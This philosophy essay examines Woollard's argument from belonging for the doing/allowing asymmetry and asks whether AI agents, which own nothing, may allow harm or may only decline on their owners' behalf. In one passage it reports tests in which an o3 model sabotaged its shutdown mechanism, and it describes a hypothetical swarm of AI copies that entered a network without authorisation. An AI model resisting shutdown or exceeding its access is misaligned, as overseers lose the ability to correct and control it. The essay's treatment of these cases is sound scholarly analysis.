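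The reply works partly because Woollard has already left out the rights that vary most in law, such as the right to sell. She gives no measure of how far the remaining rights can be reduced before something stops belonging to a person, and she concedes that much more needs to be said about this.

Another objection is that a neutral relation, belonging*, would do just as well as belonging. If your body belongs* to you, it has special protection, but the protection doesn't distinguish between harm that others do to it and harm that they allow. Woollard would then need to explain why our bodies should belong to us rather than belong* to us.

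Carl and Dora, the patient and nurse from the discussion of self-ownership, help to show what is wrong with belonging*. If Carl's body belongs* to him, Dora needs a very strong justification for letting it come to harm, just as she would for injuring it. Carl's authority over his body then extends to hers, because she must use her strength to keep him alive. Woollard argues that no neutral relation can both protect a person's body from others and leave that person free to use it. In ordinary belonging, these two protections limit each other, so Dora may use her body as she likes unless she would intrude on Carl's, and Carl's authority over his body does not extend to hers.

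This also answers Howard-Snyder's suggestion that a rule protecting only the upper half of the body would serve Quinn's purpose. Under such a rule, other people could do what they liked with your legs whenever it was for the best, so your legs would not be yours.

An opponent could still accept belonging* and give up the freedom to use one's own body. Woollard answers that people act with their bodies, so without that freedom their agency would have to serve the general good rather than their own goals. According to Linder (2021), in the article *Doing and Allowing Harm* in the journal *Balthazar*, Woollard's book extends the point by distinguishing basic agency, the capacity to act, from full-fledged agency, the ability to act on one's own goals and life plan. Someone whose body the community could claim at any moment would keep her basic agency, but she could hardly form a serious intention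 to carry out a long project, because she couldn't believe that she would be free to finish it.

Linder objects that this picture of the self is conservative. He thinks it encourages people to become whoever they already want to be, when ethics should encourage them to question their aims, especially aims that take little account of other people's suffering. But people need as much freedom to change their lives as to continue them. Someone who gives up banking to train as a nurse, for example, needs to know that her time will be her own.

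Woollard's critics also question whether the two kinds of imposition have enough in common to share a name. Causal imposition physically affects a person's body or property, while normative imposition only gives the person a duty. If the resemblance is superficial, she has two separate arguments, one for the constraint and one for the permission. Woollard grants that the differences are significant, but says that in both cases another person intrudes on what is yours. When morality requires you to stop what you are doing to help a stranger, the stranger's need restricts your use of your own body much as an intruder would.

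People who both act and suffer harm need both protections, so for them it may not matter much whether one argument supports both or each needs its own. It matters more for an agent that has nothing of its own, because the argument for the constraint against doing harm could succeed even if the argument for the permission to allow harm fails.

A final possible objection is that the account does not explain why anything belongs to anybody. If the explanation lies in autonomy or mutual respect, perhaps philosophers should argue from those values directly. Woollard answers that such an argument would still have to show why autonomy requires rules that distinguish harming from allowing harm, and that belonging supplies this connection. She also thinks it an advantage that her argument works with many theories of what belongs to whom, although she agrees that a complete theory must explain why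 our bodies are ours.

Linder thinks this missing explanation hides an injustice. He reads Woollard's book as basing claims to resources on first occupancy, the theory that whoever first takes an unowned thing wrongs nobody and may keep it. He replies that existing fortunes do not come from innocent acquisitions, that animals already occupied the land people took, and that nobody deserves to be born rich. He concludes that an asymmetry between harming and allowing harm would protect privilege if it let the wealthy keep what they hold.

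Linder goes too far in inferring that defenders of the asymmetry recognise almost no obligation to give to charity. According to Blair, Woollard holds in her book that people must make regular and non-trivial contributions, and in her 2013 paper she rejects the libertarian argument against redistributive taxation. Linder's point about unjust holdings is stronger. If a man's fortune is not morally his, the argument from belonging does not permit him to withhold it. This hardly affects Bob, whose claim to his own body does not depend on the history of property. It matters more for an AI agent, because the processors, money and accounts it works with are all external property.

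### Counterexamples to the sequence analysis

Linder also complains that Woollard patches her analysis whenever a counterexample appears, as she does with guns. In most guns, a catch called the sear holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way. So when Bob shoots Victor with his own gun, he seems only to remove a barrier that belongs to him, which would make the shooting a case of allowing harm. Woollard replies that the sear also helps to create the threat, by keeping the spring under pressure. She therefore amends the analysis so that a negative fact about the agent's resource counts as substantial when that resource is part of what leads to the harm.

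Her book adds that a negative fact counts as substantial if it contradicts our *normal presuppositions*, the things people take for granted. Suppose Smith puts on an oxygen mask and uses a device to remove all the oxygen from Jones's house. Jones dies because of an absence, but everyone takes it for granted that air contains oxygen, so the absence counts as substantial and Smith kills him. The book treats the Brake Cable case similarly. A woman who is tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals the car, can't stop on a hill, and dies. Because people expect cars to have working brakes, she counts as having harmed him.

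Blair objects that the verdicts should not depend on what people expect. In a neighbourhood where owners removed their brake cables so often that thieves knew the risk and stole cars anyway, a missing cable would surprise nobody. If the verdict depended on what people expect, the woman would then merely allow the thief's death. Similarly, if both sides in a war had for years used bombs that remove oxygen from the air, nobody would be surprised when people suffocated, but whoever detonated such a bomb would surely kill them.

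Blair's case Landslide does not depend on expectations. A car with a person inside stands at the top of a slope, and a large rock at the bottom would stop it from going over a cliff. An agent pushes the car. As it rolls, it starts a landslide that sweeps away the rock, and the car goes over the cliff. The agent obviously kills the person. But the death depends on the absence of the rock, which is an ordinary negative fact about something that doesn't belong to the victim. The chain of substantial facts seems to break there, so on Woollard's account the agent seems merely to allow the death.

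Woollard replies to Blair that the push would still matter even if the rock's absence had not depended on it. If somebody else had moved the rock at the last minute, the car would still have gone over the cliff because the agent pushed it, so the agent is not relevant solely through the missing rock. Blair answers with the example of a stabbing. A knife through the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood to the brain. If the lack of blood had not depended on the stabber, the death would not have depended on him either, so by Woollard's test he would be relevant solely through a negative fact.

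Woollard's 2013 paper supports an answer that Blair does not consider. She counts negative facts about the victim's own resources as substantial, and those resources include any unclaimed natural resource that the victim is obviously using. Jones's blood belongs to Jones, and the people near the bomb are using the air around them, so on this view the stabbing and the bombing are cases of doing harm, however common such attacks become. In Brake Cable, the woman's own car kills the thief, so the case may fall under the amendment for guns. With this answer, the analysis would no longer depend on people's expectations, but it would depend even more on who owns what.

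Blair's last objection concerns backup causes. Many philosophers have tried to separate harming from allowing by asking whether the harm would have happened without the agent. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* rejects this method because of an example by Howard-Snyder. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead while another, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan still killed him. Similarly, an AI agent that corrupts a patient's record does harm even if the operator would otherwise have started another copy of the model to do the same thing.

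Woollard therefore requires only that some step leading to the death would have been different if Sassan had acted differently, not that the death itself depend on his choice. Blair imagines a mechanism that would have fired the same gun at the same instant if the shooter had not, so the bullet would have left the barrel either way. Woollard suggested to him that a closer look will always reveal some step that did depend on the shooter, such as the pressure of his finger on the trigger. Blair suspects that a sufficiently elaborate mechanism could duplicate every step, and neither offers a full account of the kind of dependence involved.

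These objections challenge Woollard's description of doing harm more than her moral argument. Blair finds the argument from belonging the most convincing part of the book, and thinks it is probably compatible with other ways of drawing the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The argument needs some account of when one person's behaviour imposes on what belongs to another, but that account need not rely on substantial facts.

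### The rare tree

Most people think it is harder to justify destroying a rare and beautiful tree than to justify letting one be destroyed. Woollard considers this as an objection to her account, because an asymmetry that protects what belongs to people might seem not to apply to victims that can't own anything. She argues that her account predicts the judgment about the tree.

The destruction of such a tree is bad, so everyone has a reason not to bring it about. Suppose a fire is spreading towards the tree, and a farmer could save it only by giving up her own water, which her crops need. A duty to save the tree would make her water available for that purpose. Her protection against such normative imposition can defeat the reason to save the tree, so she may often let it burn.

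Now suppose she could avoid a similar loss only by cutting the tree down. A rule against felling it would not require her to use her body or property for its sake, so her protection against normative imposition gives her no defence. Woollard concludes that the reason against destroying the tree is unopposed, and that felling it is usually wrong even when it is the only way to avoid some personal loss.

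The tree is protected for a different reason than Victor is. Victor has authority over his body, so nobody may crush him even to prevent several other people from being crushed. Because the tree has no authority over anything, the only reason not to destroy it is that its destruction is bad. The destruction of several such trees is worse, so the farmer may fell one tree if that will stop a fire from reaching five others.

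| What the agent does | When the victim is a person | When the victim is a rare tree |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the harm to avoid a serious personal cost | Usually permissible | Often permissible |
| Does the harm to avoid a personal cost | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| Does the harm to one to save several others from it | Wrong | Permissible |

The claim that the reason is "unopposed" needs some qualification. Taken literally, it would mean that Bob must die of snakebite rather than push the boulder onto a rare tree, which few people would accept. His death would also be bad, and it seems reasonable to weigh it against the loss of the tree. Woollard allows for this, since she speaks only of "some personal cost" and of what is "usually" impermissible. But weighing the losses in this way gives a victim that owns nothing weaker protection than a person, even when there is only one victim.

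The tree example also limits the ownership-based answer to Blair. A person can kill a tree by stripping a ring of bark from its trunk, which stops sugars from reaching the roots. The harm depends on an absence, as it does when a stabbing victim's blood stops flowing. But if the tree owns nothing, it does not own its bark, so the rule about a victim's resources does not apply. To classify this as destroying the tree, Woollard would have to rely on the normal presupposition that trees have bark, or find some other account of doing harm.

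## The view that nothing belongs to an AI, so it has no permission to allow harm

Bob may drive past Victor because the life and the car he would have to give up are his own. An AI agent works with a developer's weights, an operator's tools and a customer's money. If none of these belongs to the agent, it cannot justify failing to help in the way Bob can. Woollard's paper does not discuss AI, but her premises suggest the following argument:

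1. The permission to allow harm protects an agent's use of what belongs to him. It shields him from normative imposition by other people's needs.
2. Nothing belongs to an AI agent, neither a body nor anything else.
3. So a requirement to help somebody does not normatively impose on an AI agent.
4. So an AI agent has no permission of its own to allow harm.

The words "of its own" matter, because an agent might still have a permission that comes from the people it works for.

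The nearest published argument is in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler 2025), which imagines future AI systems that respond to moral reasons as competent adults do. Semler concludes that such a system would have to sacrifice itself to save a person from even a minor rights violation, unless other people's interests were also at stake. Philosophers often define a person's prerogative to favour himself in terms of his own interests, and Semler thinks these systems would have no interests that count morally. The argument from belonging requires no claim about interests. If an AI acquired property of its own, that would weaken the argument from belonging but not Semler's.

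### A missing excuse is not yet a duty

If the argument is sound, an AI agent lacks one excuse for letting people come to harm, but it may still have no duty to help. Suppose a hotel porter is carrying a guest's umbrella and a stranger caught in the rain asks for it. The porter can't refuse on the ground that the umbrella is his, but he still needn't hand it over, because it belongs to the guest.

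A duty to help requires a reason to help that nothing outweighs. In Warn, where the clinic is about to give Ana a dangerous dose, her danger is a strong reason to help. Reasons against helping might include the shopkeeper's fine, or the chance that the agent has misread the record and will raise a false alarm. These reasons count even if the agent owns nothing.

It may also seem odd to speak of an AI's duties, since Semler argues that existing systems are not moral agents. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, avoid this difficulty by distinguishing the ethics *of* robots, which tells people how to build and use them, from ethics *for* robots, the rules that should guide a robot when no human is overseeing it. They think designers need ethics for robots even if robots are not moral agents like adult humans. Read as ethics for robots, the argument from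 belonging implies that designers should not write a rule that lets an AI agent ignore someone's danger because of what the agent itself would lose by helping.

### Why the constraint survives

The constraint against doing harm rests on what belongs to the victim, so it applies to an AI agent as much as to a clerk. Woollard adds in a note that this protection must have some force even when the choice is between one death and several. So an AI agent may not corrupt Ana's record, even if that is the only way to warn five other patients, just as the mountain rescuer may not push a boulder onto one man to save two.

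The rare tree is the reverse case. The tree is a victim without belongings, so the farmer may fell one tree to save five. The AI is an agent without belongings, so it cannot plead its own losses. The two cases combine as follows, leaving aside the claims of the people whose equipment the AI uses:

| | The victim is a person | The victim is a rare tree |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is a person** | May not harm one to save five; may allow harm to avoid a serious loss | May fell one to save five; may often let a tree burn to avoid a loss |
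| **The agent is an AI with no belongings** | May not harm one to save five; its own losses do not excuse allowing harm | May fell one to save five; its own losses do not excuse letting a tree burn |

An AI that looked after a forest would therefore do whatever left as many rare trees as possible standing. It could not treat people that way, because no human being is in the bottom row. Even someone with no possessions has a body, and an enslaved person's body belongs to him in Woollard's moral sense, whatever his legal status.

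In Overwrite, then, the agent can meet the tax deadline only by corrupting Ana's record, so it must let the filing be late. In Warn, it has no loss of its own to weigh against the danger to Ana. Suppose that sending the warning would use up the last of the agent's processor time and permanently end its run. If the shopkeeper would die by warning the clinic, she may stay silent. According to the argument from belonging, the agent has no such permission.

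Hutler and colleagues defend a similar constraint without appealing to ownership. Writing about robots in health care, they begin with the medical principle of nonmaleficence, or "do no harm", which they take to rule out killing one person to save five. They extend it to robots through their Partnership Principle. Under this principle, a person may not use an autonomous robot for a task unless she knows or reasonably believes that the robot will not violate her own obligations while doing it. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, so she may not assign her work to a robot that would. Otherwise people could escape their obligations by delegating to machines. Hutler and colleagues allow exceptions where little is at stake. If your robot vacuum cleaner bumps somebody's toe, you have arguably not failed in your duty to avoid kicking people, but it is different if your self-driving car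 runs over their foot.

The Partnership Principle passes the surgeon's obligations on to the robot but does not cover her permissions. She may refuse to give a patient one of her kidneys because that permission protects her body. The robot has no kidneys, so this reason for refusing does not apply to it.

A designer who copied common-sense morality into an AI might easily copy the permission to allow harm along with the constraint against causing it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", one that follows moral rules instead of always seeking the best outcome. One article gives more weight to causing harm than to allowing it. Another lets agents pursue personal ends even when they could do more good by acting differently. If a developer gave this constitution to an AI, Ana's authority over her body would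 still support the article on causing harm, but the article on personal ends would need some basis other than ownership, since on this view nothing belongs to the AI.

### Could an AI have something like a body?

The weakest point of the argument is the premise that nothing belongs to an AI. Woollard's clearest example of a belonging is a person's body, and she describes two features of that relationship. It is *non-transferable*, meaning a person cannot make someone else stand in that relationship to her body. It is also *non-defeasible*, meaning her body belongs to her while she lives, whatever relationship other people have to it. Woollard uses these features to explain how our bodies can be ours even if we may not sell them.

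Both marks concern morality, not law, so a developer's legal power to sell or delete a model doesn't prove that nothing belongs to the AI. We have to ask whether an AI agent is related to anything the way a person is related to their body.

The weights are an obvious candidate for something that belongs to an AI agent. Woollard describes her body as the thing with which she does things, and an AI agent does everything with its weights. But many agents can use one stored copy of the weights at the same time. If the shopkeeper's agent and a baker's agent use the same copy, they can't both have an exclusive say over it.

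An operator can also replace the weights. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replaces its planks. They imagine an agent that starts on one model and later receives new weights, new instructions and a new conversation history, and ask when the original agent ceases to exist. If the agent survives the change of weights, the weights are more like replaceable equipment than a body. If it does not, the weights may be essential to it, but it still shares them with every other agent that runs on them.

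A robot's hardware is a worse candidate for something that belongs to an AI. A person can't move out of their body and leave it for someone else to use, but a robot's owner can install a different model on the same hardware, and the old model can run on another robot.

A running instance, one particular run of the model, looks more promising. Another run might be exactly like it but would still be a different run. But an operator can copy an instance halfway through its work and let both copies continue. Arbel and colleagues ask which of the two would count as the original, a problem that human bodies do not raise.

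The physical resources an instance uses also belong to other people. The instance consists of computation on processors that a company owns or rents, and Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Even if the run belonged to the agent, it would not follow that the processors did, just as a dancer whose performance is her own has no claim to the stage.

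This reply does not fully rule out that the running instance belongs to the agent. Requiring an agent to stop its bookkeeping and warn a clinic changes what the run does, as well as what the processors do. If the run belonged to the agent as Bob's body belongs to Bob, the requirement would impose on the agent after all. Anyone who defends the premise must therefore explain why a run is not enough like a body. The best explanation is probably that a run is an activity and not a resource, so the agent could only have a say over the equipment that carries it out. But people also act with their bodies, and it is unclear how much of our authority over our bodies is really authority over what we do.

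Some AI systems behave as though they were defending their own runs. Arbel and colleagues describe tests, published by Palisade Research in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down the machine rather than the model. This behaviour matters for safety, but it does not show that the run belongs to the model, just as the man who seized the wallet in McMahan's case Theft did not come to own it by trying to keep it.

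Identifying the owner is also a problem. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult models from other companies, and months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can say which system did it, or even how many agents were involved. Arbel and colleagues propose counting any group of AI entities that pursues a coherent set of goals as one agent, which might turn out to be a model, an instance, a single conversation or a mixed swarm. Uncertainty about where one agent ends and another begins does not prove that nothing belongs to any of them, but ownership requires a particular owner, and for AI agents it is often unclear who that would be.

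### Is a compute allowance like a borrowed car?

A person's belongings can include things less intimate than their body, even temporarily, as when Bob borrows a car and it is his for now. An operator can reserve processor time for an agent and keep every other program off it until the task is finished. The agent then decides whether to use that time to recheck the figures or read more receipts, so perhaps the time belongs to the agent for now, as the borrowed car belongs to Bob.

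The comparison fails because, on Woollard's view, a thing belongs to someone only if he can use it for his own ends. Bob may drive the borrowed car to the hospital or the beach, but the agent may use its processor time only for the shopkeeper's accounts. Its allowance of processor time is more like a delivery company's van, which the courier can drive by any route but only to deliver the company's parcels.

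Lenders also restrict what borrowers may do. Bob's friend might forbid him to take the car abroad and want it back by six. Within those limits, Bob still chooses where to go and why, whereas with a task allowance someone else has already chosen the purpose.

An operator could change that by telling an agent that it may use a tenth of its processor time however it likes. The agent could then use that time for its own ends, if it has any. Arbel and colleagues think that AI systems do have goals, but only in the sense that the systems behave as if they were pursuing goals rationally. They consider these goals the systems' own because training, standing instructions and users' requests combine to produce goals that no human fully controls. This limited sense is enough for their legal proposal, since penalties can influence anything that behaves this way.

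Semler argues that existing systems have no mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally. If so, a system given free processor time seems to have no purposes of its own to use it for. Woollard's argument defends people's freedom to pursue their own goals, so it seems to require goals in a fuller sense than Arbel and colleagues have in mind. Losing that freedom hardly seems to matter for a system if we attribute goals to it only because doing so helps us predict what it will do.

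Even if the free allowance belonged to the agent, its permission to allow harm would be weak, because external possessions have less protection than bodies and an emergency can override that permission. An agent with some processor time of its own would still have to use it to warn the clinic about Ana.

### Property through an algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues go further than an allowance and propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans would own each A-corp and have to disclose their ownership, while AI systems would run it. The human owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could then spend the A-corp's assets and delegate limited powers. It might let one copy of itself make purchases of up to $100 and let another inspect network settings without changing them.

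The proposal is meant to make AI systems accountable. An AI agent needs compute to run, and money and energy to achieve its goals. A court that can confiscate an A-corp's assets therefore has some power over the AI systems that run it, whether or not they care about obeying the law. The A-corp would also let people trace an AI's actions to a human owner, who could lose the value of their stake.

Under this scheme, the A-corp would hold legal title, not any AI. Arbel and colleagues say that subordinate AI systems could not receive a literal paycheck, because they would have no legal identity for holding money. The manager could reward them only by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources on their own goals. A human finance director similarly controls large sums that don't belong to her, so she can't justify refusing to spend company money on a rescue by saying that the money is hers.

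But the lack of legal title does not settle whether something belongs to an AI, since Woollard explicitly separates moral belonging from legal ownership. Belonging depends on whose use the assets are for. Under the proposal, an AI with the owner's key could spend the assets as it liked. If a human owner really left them to the AI for its own purposes, the AI would have exclusive control over them and could use them for its own ends, which are roughly the two rights that Woollard thinks belonging involves. It would then be hard to claim that nothing belonged to the AI without denying that it had ends of its own.

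If the owner instead created the A-corp to run a warehouse at a profit, the stock and the money would be for the owner's benefit, and the AI manager would be in the finance director's position. The legal form is the same in both cases, so creating A-corps by law would not by itself determine what belongs to an AI.

An AI with its own money would still lack Bob's strongest reason for refusing to help. Bob needs the car to save his life, and his life belongs to him even if the car is borrowed. An A-corp could buy the processors that keep an AI running, but it could not make the run itself belong to the AI. Whether the run belongs to the AI depends on whether a run is enough like a body.

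### Does making something settle who owns it?

A developer might say that these comparisons are unnecessary because the company built the AI, so the AI and everything it produces belong to the company. Nozick's theory of property seems to support this, since under it, people own what they make from materials they are entitled to use.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to that principle in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). A pregnant woman makes a child with her own body, from food that is hers and sperm that someone has given her. By Nozick's principle, she owns the child. Since everyone has a mother, everyone would start life owned by someone else rather than by himself. Yet Nozick's theory depends on people's rights over themselves. Locke had avoided the problem by saying that God, not parents, makes children, but Nozick found that answer unsatisfactory.

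A libertarian can reply that a child's right to her own body takes priority over her mother's claim as maker. This is sensible, but it means that making something gives you ownership of it only if it has no prior claim to itself. Vallentyne makes the same kind of exception for autonomous and sentient robots.

A developer therefore can't prove that nothing belongs to an AI just by pointing out that it trained the model. It would also have to show that the AI has no prior claim, which is the question at issue. But Okin's objection doesn't show that the AI has a claim either. The objection works against Nozick because we are already certain that children don't belong to their mothers. A mother does own the bread she bakes, so the fact that somebody made an AI doesn't show whether it is more like the child or the bread.

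The premise that nothing belongs to an AI has to rest on the comparisons with bodies and borrowed cars. Those comparisons support it fairly well for weights, hardware and task allowances, but leave more doubt about running instances and assets that humans might one day give an AI to use as it likes. Woollard can't remove that doubt, because she leaves open what makes our bodies ours.

### Scheffler's argument from regulating one's own conduct

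The asymmetry between harming and allowing harm might apply to an AI for reasons that don't depend on anything belonging to it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave an argument of this kind in 2004, claiming that treating one another as responsible agents requires some distinction between doing and allowing, whatever the correct analysis turns out to be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the paper rich and difficult to interpret, and finds two main steps in it. Scheffler begins by arguing that to hold yourself to a moral requirement, you have to see it as your job to regulate your conduct in accordance with reasons. But regulating your conduct is something you do, not something you merely allow to happen. So in holding yourself to any moral requirement, you already accept a special responsibility for what you do.

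Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this special responsibility. If morality required only that each person make the best possible use of every opportunity to affect the world, we would judge conduct purely by whether it produced the best available outcome. But when we hold people to moral requirements, we think that violators deserve blame, and whether they deserve it does not depend on whether blaming them would have good results. Scheffler concludes that a purely instrumental morality is unstable, because holding people to it requires a view of agency incompatible with it.

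This argument does not rely on the agent having a body or property. If an AI system regulated its conduct according to reasons, it would have a special responsibility for corrupting Ana's record that it would not have for failing to warn the clinic. Overwrite would then be harder to justify than Warn, even for an agent that owned nothing.

It is less clear that the AI would regain the permission to allow harm. Scheffler's argument supports "some distinction of this kind", but an agent can have a special responsibility for what it does without being free to ignore dangers it could easily remove. In Warn, the agent would still need a reason for staying silent. The more familiar source of such a reason is the prerogative to favour one's own interests, which Scheffler also defends. Semler cites him when arguing that artificial moral agents would lack this prerogative. So an AI might meet the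 conditions for Scheffler's asymmetry and still lack the prerogative.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose 1991 paper Woollard compares with her own, gives another argument that does not depend on property. Shiffrin argued that people need some freedom not to do what would be best overall. Without it, every choice would be between acting rightly and acting wrongly, and nobody could simply decide how to live. This supports a permission more directly than Scheffler's argument does. But it would apply to an AI agent only if the agent had a similar need to make its own choices, and an agent whose user has already told it what to do has no evident need to.

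Scheffler's argument may not apply to AI. His second step depends on blame, and Hutler and colleagues doubt that blame, anger and demands for apology are appropriate responses to robots. When they call a robot responsible for a harm, they mean only that the harm is among those it must avoid or prevent. His first step depends on regulating one's conduct in accordance with reasons, which involves more than following a control program. A thermostat, for example, regulates temperature without having any reasons. In a thesis from January 2025, Semler found that the AI systems of the time were not responsive to moral reasons, but saw no obstacle in principle to building one that was. Scheffler's asymmetry may therefore apply to AI systems later, even if they never own anything.

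### A robot's sphere of responsibility

If an AI agent has no permission to allow harm, it may seem that it should never spend time on tasks like bookkeeping, because someone is always in danger and the agent could be looking for ways to help. In human morality, the permission to allow harm keeps this demand from taking over a person's whole life. An AI agent without that permission needs some other limit on what it must do, or nobody could use it for ordinary work.

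Hutler and colleagues suggest such a limit. They argue that "do no harm" is too vague to guide a robot until designers specify its *sphere of responsibility*, the harms it must avoid or prevent. The sphere depends on the robot's task, abilities and surroundings, not on anything it owns. A care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor. But if it can perceive that someone up there is hurt, it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. It may also have to stop a small child from swallowing a dangerous object, though not a competent adult from taking a risk.

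The task can even affect whether a failure counts as causing harm. In an example from Hutler and colleagues, a surgical robot doesn't remove a sponge from an incision, and the patient gets an infection. They say the robot caused the infection rather than merely allowing it, because removing the sponge was part of a job it had already taken on.

This way of drawing the line can conflict with Woollard's. Suppose the clinic had installed the agent in Warn to check doses, and the agent failed to report the error. Hutler and colleagues could say that the agent caused Ana's injury by failing to do its job. On Woollard's analysis, the agent's silence would still be a negative fact about its behaviour, so the agent would seem only to have allowed the injury, however serious its failure. Designers who adopted a rule against causing harm would therefore need to decide which account to use.

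The shopkeeper's agent has a different job, bookkeeping, which doesn't include checking doses, so its silence in Warn would count as allowing harm on either account. It doesn't have to search other people's records for mistakes, but it has already found this one and can send a message, much as the care robot can call an ambulance for someone upstairs. Warning the clinic is therefore plausibly within its sphere of responsibility, even though nobody assigned it the task.

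Hutler and colleagues don't fully explain why a task should limit what a robot must do for people in danger. They regard the acceptable trade-offs as partly a political question, for democratic institutions to settle. A more immediate explanation is that the people who assign the task have a say over the robot and the time and money it would use to help.

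## The view that the AI's permission comes from the people whose resources it uses

When an AI agent interrupts its work to help a stranger, someone else bears the burden: their processors run longer, their prepaid budget shrinks, or they miss a deadline. An agent with nothing of its own has no permission of its own to allow harm, but perhaps it can decline to help for the sake of the person who would bear that burden.

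### Declining on the owner's behalf

The argument for a derived permission of this kind starts from the same account of belonging that seemed to leave the agent without an excuse:

1. What belongs to a person has some protection against normative imposition by other people's needs.
2. An AI agent can help a stranger only by using what belongs to somebody.
3. So a requirement that the agent help imposes on that somebody.
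4. So where the owner could permissibly refuse to bear the cost, the agent may decline to help.

This view is also an inference from Woollard's premises about people. It is compatible with Semler's position, because Semler allows an artificial moral agent to refuse to sacrifice itself when other people's interests are at stake.

Step 3 goes slightly beyond normative imposition as Woollard defines it, because the requirement falls on the agent but the resources belong to the shopkeeper. But if every agent she used had to spend her money on strangers in need, then even if nobody asked her for anything, she would have as little say over that money as a driver has over a car he must offer each morning to anyone who needs it more.

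Impoverished Village, an example Woollard takes from McMahan, supports the step. Through a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a remote village, and you tell him not to. Woollard thinks you merely allow the villagers to die. Although the accountant has made all the arrangements, Woollard counts you as the one providing the aid because the money is yours. If the owner of the money provides the aid, then a demand for aid is a demand on the owner, even if someone else has to make the payment.

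Delegation gives another reason to accept the argument. Under the Partnership Principle of Hutler and colleagues, a surgeon can't escape her obligations by handing her work to a robot. It would be odd if people who delegated kept all their obligations but lost their permissions. The shopkeeper may spend some of her savings on a new oven, even though a stranger needs the money more. If she lost that freedom as soon as an AI agent managed her savings, using one would expose everything she owned to claims she could have refused in person.

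### The trustee

Suppose a trustee manages a fund for an orphan, and a stranger asks him to use it to pay for an operation. Like the porter with the guest's umbrella, the trustee is allowed to refuse only because the money belongs to someone else.

The trustee isn't free to say yes, either. Bob may give up his own life for Victor by driving his car into the boulder's path, but the trustee would wrong the orphan by giving away the orphan's money. In Woollard's terms, an AI agent that spends a customer's budget against her wishes causally imposes on her, since it affects what belongs to her. So the agent normally has to decline if the owner has refused to help and was entitled to refuse, and it should carry out her wish if she has agreed. "Permission" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what the agent has, because the choice belongs to the owner.

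Unlike an AI agent, the trustee has means of his own. If he sees a child drowning in a pond on his way to the bank, he has to wade in, even if it ruins his own suit. He seldom has to ask whether he may spend trust money on a rescue. Because an AI agent owns nothing, it has to ask whether it may use someone else's resources every time it could rescue someone.

### What agents may spend under the law

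The common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has detailed rules about an agent's authority to spend a principal's money. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that designers can use these rules by analogy to identify the harms they should prevent, although it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent.

A human agent owes the principal loyalty, must keep the principal's property separate from his own, and may do only what the principal has authorized. No set of instructions covers everything, so his authority includes whatever he reasonably believes the principal has consented to. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier when others charge $100 or $75. Given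 the urgency, the assistant probably had authority to choose it, and the employer would have to reimburse the fee if the assistant had paid it.

The courier's fee serves the employer's purpose, whereas a warning to the clinic serves Ana. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that an agent's authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Warning the clinic is neither necessary nor incidental to filing a tax return. But an agent must also interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants. It could reasonably infer that the shopkeeper would rather pay $200 than let a patient receive a dangerous dose, but not that she would like the rest of her budget to go to a famine appeal.

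Guessing is often unnecessary. Kolt notes that an agent may have to seek clarification, and has to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. An AI agent that notices the error in Ana's dose should therefore tell the shopkeeper if it can. Doing so uses almost no resources and leaves the decision with the owner.

The common law doctrine of agency of necessity covers emergencies in which there is no time to ask the owner. It allowed a ship's master who couldn't reach the owner of a perishable cargo to sell it before it rotted. But the doctrine exists to protect the owner's property, so it didn't allow the master to give the cargo away in a starving port.

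A case from Washington State comes closer to Warn. In March 1994, Kevin Gardner was waiting in an armoured truck outside a bank in Spokane while his partner was inside. He saw the bank manager run out, and The Seattle Times' *Guard Who Left Truck To Save Life Wins Ruling* (1996) reports that a man with a knife was chasing her. Gardner broke company rules by leaving the truck to help her, and his employer, Loomis Armored, fired him.

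The state's Supreme Court sided with Gardner. Justice Dolliver (1996), in *Gardner v. Loomis Armored Inc*, held that an employer violates public policy by firing someone who broke a company rule to help a person in danger of serious injury or death. The court left the rule in place and, in the passage quoted in FindLaw's *Washington is an At-Will State Isn’t It?*, accepted that it was important and that drivers take a great risk by leaving the truck. But Loomis could not fire Gardner for breaking it, because he had seen a woman in imminent, life-threatening danger and had reasonably believed he had to intervene to save her. A judge who wrote separately in the case objected that the court had never before used public policy to protect an employee who broke a work rule.

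The ruling protects a rescuer without establishing that Gardner had a duty to rescue anybody. He also risked his own body, which Loomis did not own even though it had hired his time. An AI agent has nothing comparable to risk. So the case gives some support to the idea that an owner's instructions should yield when a life is in imminent danger, but very little to the idea that an agent may spend an owner's money on any good cause.

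### Two duties to help strangers

If an AI agent's permission comes from an owner, it can't be broader than the owner's own. If the shopkeeper would have to pay for a warning herself, her agent can't refuse to pay just to save her money. So we need to know how much owners must do for strangers.

Blair reports that Woollard argues in her book for two duties of aid. The first is to make substantial one-off sacrifices to save strangers in emergencies in which you are personally involved. The second is to make regular, non-trivial contributions in response to ongoing need. Blair illustrates the first duty with a rescuer who breaks an arm while saving a drowning child, and the second with someone who consistently gives a small part of her income to organizations that relieve poverty.

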